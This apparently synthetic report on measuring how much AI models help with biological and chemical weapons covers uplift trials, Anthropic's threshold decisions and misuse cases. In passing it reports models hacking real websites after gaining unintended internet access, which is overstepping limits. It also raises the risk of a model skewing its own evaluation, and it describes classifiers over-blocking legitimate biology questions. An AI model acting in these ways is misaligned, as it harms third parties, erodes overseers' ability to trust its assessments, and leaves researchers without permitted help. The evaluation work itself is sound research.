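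In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator who publishes as thezvi, reports that the graders estimated it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times faster.

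The same exercise gave much less impressive results for quality, and no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The report with the highest overall score came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that human expertise still made a difference. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. It cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated small variations on existing work. Red-teamers had made similar complaints about Opus 4.6 nine months earlier. Anthropic had also reported in September that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

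Graders estimated the 15 days without measuring how long the work took people unaided. The estimate is also of time saved on what the teams produced, which is of limited use if the plan is unworkable. A well-resourced group could probably spare three weeks. Saving time would matter more if it let a team test and discard many ideas, but so would the model's poor judgement about which ideas to keep. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

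### Novices at a laboratory bench

In all the trials described so far, participants produced a document. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran a much larger trial in which participants had to complete practical tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus commonly used in research,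 and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Each participant had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but no instructions beyond a statement of the goal. They had to find out which materials they needed and pick them from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

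The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2% of their group), compared with five people without models (6.6%). These results are no evidence that the models helped anyone finish.

It can't rule out a substantial effect either, because so few people finished. Suppose the models had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference between groups of this size would be:

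√(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 ÷ 77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The true difference of 6.6 points would then be only about 1.4 standard errors, but the researchers' test required roughly 1.6 for significance. So a trial of this size would have missed a doubling more than half the time.

The models appear more helpful on less demanding measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

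The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it is probably the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

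Participants' opinions were an unreliable guide to whether models helped. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is a reason to be cautious about the 13 and 14 participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. They may well be right, but confirming it would require a control group.

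### Larger gains on paper

A trial with written tasks, published in the same month, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, including the VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat human experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

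| Trial | Participants | Time | Product | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, creative biology | 20 PhD biologists | Up to 20 hours | Written report | About twice the control group's score |
| Anthropic, virology protocol (Opus 4.6) | PhD-level experts | 3 days | Written protocol | Fewer critical failures than the control group, but still 6.6 of 18 |
| Mythos 5.2 exercise | 16 in each scenario | 16 hours | Written report | Estimated saving of about three working weeks, feasibility no higher than 3 out of 10 |
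| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Up to 13 hours | Written answers | About four times as accurate as the control group |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

The gains were largest when people answered set questions, smaller when they wrote whole plans, and smallest when they worked in the laboratory. This order makes sense because a novice who copies a correct answer from a model gets full marks on a question, but one who copies a correct protocol still has to carry it out, and a mistake in any of its many steps can spoil the result. The trials also used different people, models and scoring, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a fourfold improvement on written problems clearly doesn't show that people would improve fourfold in the laboratory.

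Anthropic's results agree with the independent ones in this respect. Its biologists wrote better documents with Claude, but these still contained too many serious mistakes or too few workable ideas. If anything, the laboratory trial suggests that the company's written trials overstate the practical help, at least for novices.

### How much hands-on skill protects

One explanation for the laboratory result is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which text conveys badly. If so, better models would give novices only limited help.

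The task of assembling DNA seemed to support this. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection, which is purely a matter of analysis. By the original count, 56 of the people with models requested the correct materials, yet only 12 went on to produce the right result:

12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

On these figures, most people knew what to do and couldn't do it.

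Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, of which the correct ones were only a part, and had then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, 27 used an incorrect combination in their last attempt, including four whom the original count had already marked as wrong. Four more chose correctly but used the wrong method. That left 29 who could possibly have succeeded:

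12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

In the original count, 44 people appeared to know what to do but failed at the lab work. In the new count, 27 of them (about 61%) had gone wrong in the planning, and the models had frequently given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift, even if the physical work is just as hard.

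The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan may be too high an estimate for the rest. People who worked out the right fragments were perhaps more careful or more able, so the others might have done worse in the lab even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. Even among the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 didn't succeed, so practical skill, or at least something other than the plan, remained a serious obstacle.

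The results across tasks also suggest that models can help with more than theory. Models helped most with cell culture, which requires a steady routine and good technique, because participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for it. They helped less with DNA assembly, where they often got the sequences and materials wrong. People can evidently learn some practical skills fairly well from text, and 60% of the participants with models also uploaded images for analysis. In February Anthropic said it had funded longer studies of how much tacit knowledge and laboratory skill affect the risk.

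### Small groups and earlier versions

Human trials are scarce, and most have been small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had published a human trial. That trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan. Hong and colleagues write that earlier hands-on laboratory studies were rare and mostly either very short or limited to ten people or fewer.

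With groups this small, only large effects stand out. If Anthropic divided its 20 biologists evenly, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be:

spread of individual scores × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45 × spread

where "spread" means the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average. To be statistically significant, the difference would have to be almost as large as that spread. A doubled score may clear this bar, but a moderate improvement from one Claude model to the next probably would not. Anthropic's finding of no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that the two were equally helpful.

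Trials with experts are harder to run well than trials with novices because experts differ more from one another. Two novices with no laboratory experience are roughly interchangeable, but someone who has grown cells for three years and someone who has studied viruses for twenty both count as experts and may perform very differently. Random assignment evens out such differences in a large group but not reliably in a group of ten. Trials with experts matter most for novel weapons, because the danger thresholds for those weapons concern experts.

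Because the human trials and red teaming took so long, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6, not on the model it released. It justified this by showing that the two scored similarly on the automated tests. This is reasonable up to a point, since several of those tests could still detect a large gain in knowledge. But Anthropic had turned to human trials because the automated tests no longer provided enough information. If the model's judgement, which the red-teamers had found lacking, improved after the snapshot, the improvement might not have appeared in either the automated tests or the human trials.

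An eight-week laboratory trial is even harder to fit into a release schedule. The results of Active Site's trial appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but covered models from mid-2025. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people behind the trial, therefore recommends a series of trials separate from model releases, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still reflect what people can do. It identifies skilled staff, especially people who can run such trials, as the main shortage, ahead of money. It also recommends that companies prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

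Even a large, well-run trial may overestimate or underestimate the real risk, and GovAI does not say which. The novices in the laboratory had equipment, materials and safety training that a criminal would have to find without help. But they worked alone and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined group could work together for longer.

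## How small or partial help is judged against thresholds

On February 10, 2026, after releasing the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report, mostly about harm that models start themselves. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the report's account of the desktop findings, which included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other heinous crimes. "Small" can mean at least five things here, some much less reassuring than others.

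### Five meanings of "small"

The length of a model's answer is a poor guide to how much it helps. For a beginner trying to build a violin, one sentence explaining why the last three cracked could help more than a long manual.

If the model instead repeats widely available information, its uplift over a search engine is small. The mustard gas instructions are probably an example, since they were detailed but concerned an old and well-documented weapon.

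Help can also be small because it concerns an easy step, such as cutting the wood roughly to size. Keeping the gang's accounts seems to be such a step, since ordinary software can add up figures. But a gang can't easily hire an honest bookkeeper, so a discreet one may be worth more to it than the difficulty of the work suggests.

Rare help is a different matter. A model that refuses 99 requests out of 100 will probably refuse any one request, but a persistent user can ask again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting help at least once in 100 attempts would be:

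1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Monitoring and account bans matter here because they can stop a user long before the hundredth attempt.

Finally, the beginner might have no tools and no patience, and would almost certainly fail however much advice they got. Help makes almost no difference to one such person, but it can matter across a large number of people. If a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds one expected success for every 10,000 people who try. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly describes the danger behind the ASL-3 threshold as large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model.

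Developers assess capabilities using models that don't refuse, so how often a model agrees to help doesn't affect their conclusion. Even if Opus 4.6 had written the mustard gas instructions every time, that would have been little evidence of whether it had reached the CBRN-4 threshold.

### Averages that mix severity with frequency

The scores from Anthropic's automated audit combine how bad the help was with how often it occurred, so occasional grave help and constant trivial help can get the same score. Suppose a judge scores each conversation from 0, for no harmful help, to 10, for the gravest. If Model A gives help scored 8 in a quarter of its conversations and none in the rest, and Model B gives help scored 2 in every conversation, both average 2.

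Model A: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0 = 2

Model B: 1 × 2 = 2

The two models have the same average, but most people would much rather release Model B. A third model that gave grave help in only 1% of conversations would average 0.08 and appear 25 times better than Model B, even though Model B never gives serious help.

Anthropic therefore added plots to the Opus 4.6 system card that separate severity from frequency, so a reader can see how often a model scored 7 or more. For the invented models, those rates are 25%, 0% and 1%, which rank the models more usefully than the averages do. The ranking still depends on a judgement about where to set the cutoff. At a cutoff of 2, Model B would look worst, with a rate of 100%.

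Separate plots can't show a failure that didn't occur during the audit. If 50 investigations concerned a particular weapon and the model had a 1% chance of giving seriously harmful help in each, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them produced such help (0.99⁵⁰). The plots also omit the mustard gas case because Anthropic excluded the desktop pilot from its scores.

### What a test can rule out

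Propensity scores describe how a model behaves, but judging whether it has reached a threshold requires a conclusion about what it can do. Failing a rule-out test suggests that a model lacks the ability in question, but passing doesn't show that the model has it, just as passing an eyesight check doesn't show that someone can drive. Passing a rule-in test can show that the model has the ability, although a single failure doesn't prove otherwise.

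Failing to rule out a danger therefore doesn't show that the danger exists. Many frontier models now pass the easy tests but not the hard ones.

Even when a model scores clearly below a threshold, it may be more capable than the test showed if the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations during the previous year had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

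Opus 4.6 was one of the models in between. Anthropic concluded, partly from its human trials, that the model did not cross CBRN-4, but called this conclusion "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like". It described its rule-out tests as early proxies for the threshold. It also said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

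Companies respond differently to such uncertainty, and Anthropic's own response has varied. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower weapons threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026 it faced a similar problem with the threshold for automating its own research, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that threshold. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold. It still wrote the kind of sabotage report that the higher level would have required.

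For CBRN-4, Anthropic promised more work on threats, tests and safeguards but did not adopt the next level of protection. This is defensible if the human trials were good evidence, but it is a weaker precaution than Anthropic took with Opus 4.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence, according to its system card. Fortune (2025) describes the agent as the first OpenAI product to receive that rating.

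The results in the card were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, though all scored above the average human baseline of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

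Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it had substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They believed inexperienced users would still need laboratory skill and critical judgement, because the model's wrong details could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. They considered the real threat to be a resourceful, persistent novice.

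OpenAI rated the new model High because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the new one was a little better. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but that together such gains could push a model past the threshold.

The precaution also makes sense as a choice between two kinds of mistake. A developer should apply the stronger safeguards when:

chance the model is dangerous × cost of missing it > chance it is not × cost of needless safeguards

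As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that missing the danger would do 50 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 50 = 5 without safeguards and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with them, so the developer should add safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. Needless safeguards mainly harm biologists whose legitimate questions get blocked, but that harm would have to be much larger to change the answer.

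*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. But Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published by RAND, that existing models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons, which would make OpenAI's rating overdue.

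Like Brent and McKelvey, OpenAI's experts worried about a novice who persists. The two assessments differ over how far persistence can make up for a model's mistakes. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's claim, at least for beginners, but it was too small to be conclusive.

A precautionary rating is less informative to outsiders than one based on a demonstrated ability, because a reader who sees only "High" can't tell whether OpenAI found the ability or couldn't rule it out. OpenAI also used the precautionary justification for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, again without definitive evidence. Later, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High for biology and chemistry.

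OpenAI has applied the same logic to hacking. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Who makes the decision

Someone has to make a yes-or-no decision from this evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together on each risk report, but under the 2026 process the Responsible Scaling Officer decides alone on the updates that come with new models.

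Anthropic tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board, about a risk report decision after making it. It needs their approval in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

OpenAI's leadership decides with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, while Google weighs mixed evidence in its safety case. At all three companies, the people who decide also have commercial reasons to release the model.

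The evidence is also not fully independent of the models being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment in this way, although it found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant.

### How Anthropic rewrote CB-2

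These decisions became harder during 2026 as Anthropic's models approached CB-2, its category for help with novel weapons. Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 on May 26, when version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Its August 2026 risk report used the new wording.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
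| What the model can do | "significantly help" them make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| How bad the result could be | Damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
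| Baseline | None in the definition | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said it changed the definition to "better track the threat model of concern", and it considers the change a clarification. Two days later, it wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that its earlier arguments for placing models below CB-2 would also work under the new definition.

The new wording is narrower because it requires the model to replace a rare kind of expert, where significant help used to be enough. In his review of the August report, thezvi calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. The new wording is also wider because it covers disasters on the scale of COVID-19, while the old one required something far worse. Critics who complain that Anthropic simply raised the bar overlook this wider scope.

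### The verdicts from April to November

Anthropic placed every model in this table below CB-2. The models appear in the order in which it assessed them.

| Model | Wording in force | Grounds or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Old | Weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad |
| Opus 4.8 | New | Weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
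| Mythos 5 | New | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Mythos 5.1 | New | Poor strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance when experts tested it |
| Opus 5.5 | New | No improvement on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2 | New | Poor judgement of novelty, and no plan rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 against the threshold by comparing it with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold and Opus 4.8 was weaker, so Anthropic ran only automated tests, without human trials or expert red teaming. For chemistry, it likewise took the findings on Mythos Preview as an upper limit for Opus 4.8. Chemical red-teamers had found that Mythos Preview could save an attacker time with the literature but made careless errors that would lead to failure.

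This saves months of work, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at something that matters. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated weapons-related tests. Anthropic attributed one of these results mainly to a grading program that had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. On the other test, Opus 4.8 was better at predicting how a whole set of biological sequences would perform but worse at picking out the best ones. Anthropic judged that this result did not indicate a material increase in uplift. Both explanations are plausible, and they show that much of a verdict can depend on which results a developer discounts.

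Mythos 5 came closest to the threshold, judging by Anthropic's own description. The company called the judgement much less clear and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the level of help in the old definition, which was to "significantly help" threat actors. The old definition also required damage far beyond COVID-19, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have met it, but Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that the model fell short. The new definition was already in force by then, and that timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold with Mythos 5 in mind.

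The August risk report assessed risk, which takes safeguards into account, as well as capability. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but emphasised substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. A model could cross CB-2 and still pose a low risk if its safeguards worked well. For the same reason, Anthropic says it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place.

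### Objections to the verdicts

The outside reviewers who assessed the decision on LessWrong agreed, based on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, which depended mostly on the judgement of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons.

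Simple arithmetic shows why the number matters. Suppose nine experts try to get dangerous help and all of them fail. Even if 28% of such experts could succeed, nine failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

With three experts, the corresponding figure is 63%. This calculation treats each expert as a single pass or fail, which is too harsh because someone who spends hours with a model learns a lot about why it fails. But a developer can't have much confidence that a weakness is general when only three people have looked for it.

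The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which gives the model measurements of biological sequences and asks it to design better sequences, underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

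Cost is a rough measure of whether a comparison between a model and a person is fair, because a model can try far more ideas in an hour. The results for Opus 4.8 give the objection some support. When Anthropic gave that model and Mythos Preview eight earlier attempts to learn from, twice the tokens and up to 24 hours, both did better. The improvement may have come from the earlier attempts instead of the extra resources, and the same change for Mythos 5.1 might not have altered the verdict. However, a finding that a model falls below a threshold is only as reliable as the effort put into testing it, and giving the model more computing is an inexpensive way to check.

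Mowshowitz raised a more basic problem in November. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the scores have gone up a little, and decides by feel. He thinks most of these decisions have been good, but worries that a company under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the latest increase doesn't count. In his August review he argued that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing is harmless, and that they should require much stronger grounds than they now do before loosening a rule while a decision is pending.

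In October 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to stop relying on tests chosen in advance and instead require a positive argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests may miss new dangers or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic still declines to say in much detail which results would settle the question.

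Anthropic's experience with another threshold supports this caution, since a precise number chosen too early can still measure the wrong thing. For automated AI research, Anthropic did set a numerical threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but had to revise the definition in April and again in July, partly because people could read "doubling" in more than one way.

That is a good argument against letting one score decide everything, but a weaker one against naming any result in advance. Anthropic already names such results for individual tests. Before its creative biology trial, it committed to treating the outcome as worrying if two conditions were both met, and for its virology trial it set a threshold for the number of critical failures. It could do the same for CB-2 by stating, for example, which feasibility score in an exercise like the one for Mythos 5.2 would require it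 either to treat the threshold as crossed or to explain publicly why not. Experts would still make the judgement, but outsiders could see when the evidence had reached a level that Anthropic had earlier considered alarming.

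## Evidence from real use, and what a lack of public incidents shows

Developers can also study what people ask their models to do. Classifiers scan the traffic, investigators look into suspicious accounts, and some companies publish a selection of cases.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account of possible biological misuse. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. Except for one case of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), they all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos.

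### Five biology cases

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can help in developing vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

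Anthropic found a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries where it offers no service use AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the other AI developers affected, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, so blocking the application had not stopped the project or Claude's involvement in it.

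| Research | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya gain-of-function | Blocked the grant application | Editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
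| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Mostly did not block it | A catalogue of toxins and software for optimising them |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it | Research help and quarterly progress reports |

The classifier let most of the last three projects through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, was about ways of weakening a virus. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer a scientist's intent from highly technical questions, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

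Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and withheld their names, institutions and countries. Some of the suspicious behavior has an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to evade its regional restrictions to use Claude even for harmless work. Other details are harder to explain innocently, such as one researcher's instruction to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

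Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked groups use Claude for research with both peaceful and military applications, not as evidence of an imminent attack. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, stays within that claim by describing research that "could have led to biological weapons". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes beyond it by stating that scientists used the models to develop such weapons.

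The cases show more about demand for help than about uplift. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited, mainly clerical help. Claude probably saved a good deal of time on the orthopoxvirus application, but nobody knows how good the application was, and because real use has no control group, nobody knows how long its author would have needed without Claude.

Intent is much clearer in some of Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the case shows that a model can contribute to a real weapons programme for some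 time before the developer stops it.

### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, and that attackers mostly used AI to speed up old methods and did not gain new offensive abilities. Its examples were scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and authoritarian governments' control of populations. Google has published a tracker on distillation attacks, which Anthropic mentions, but those attacks are a different problem from helping someone build a weapon.

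A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026, described in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026), reported that hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer but lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

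Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, adds that most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI, and that scientists and defence experts checked some of the answers. The Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the users. The number of users is also hard to interpret, because crime writers, students and worried parents ask about poisons too. An employee's opinion that a schoolchild could follow a guide is weaker evidence than a trial, and in the laboratory study with 153 novices, people often failed even with a model's help.

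OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. The public learned of these conversations from journalists, who had spoken to current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its platform before September. The lack of published cases was therefore never good evidence that nobody had asked AI models for help with biological weapons.

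Whether these conversations count as incidents depends on the definition. The public monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the ChatGPT answers under "incident or hazard" in its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). That category is wide enough to include dangerous answers that have not led to any known injury. People who say there have been "no incidents" usually mean something narrower, such as no known attack.

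### What monitoring can miss

A company can investigate only the activity it can see. Some business customers use Claude under arrangements that store no record of their conversations, and resellers can hide dozens of people behind one account. If a user switches between providers, each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different models at different stages.

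The content can also look harmless. One of Anthropic's weapons cases involved a procurement manager in Moscow whose requests for quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each seemed ordinary. Claude's work for this manager resembles the gang's bookkeeping in the desktop pilot. A monitor that judges one message at a time tends to miss such cases.

Anthropic's own systems had a larger gap. For eleven months, until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not cover contractors' chats. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 contractors, who rated and tested the company's models, produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have come across the conversations during normal work. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not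 have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its CB-1 category.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, as well as 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

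That conclusion is reasonable, but the review was weakest where an attacker would most likely have been. Anthropic believes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so a malicious one would have looked much like the others, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts.

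Short conversations are also only partly reassuring. thezvi points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single exchange could make a substantial difference.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". A second failure on the same platforms supports this. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

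Anthropic has missed other problems for longer. thezvi notes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. The models started these harms themselves, but the incidents show that a company can overlook serious events even on computers it controls.

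### False alarms and the loosened biology blocks

Monitoring also produces many false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had expected to block many legitimate users but preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained about harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping halfway through a task.

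In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology blocks by about 85% in testing. Fable should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

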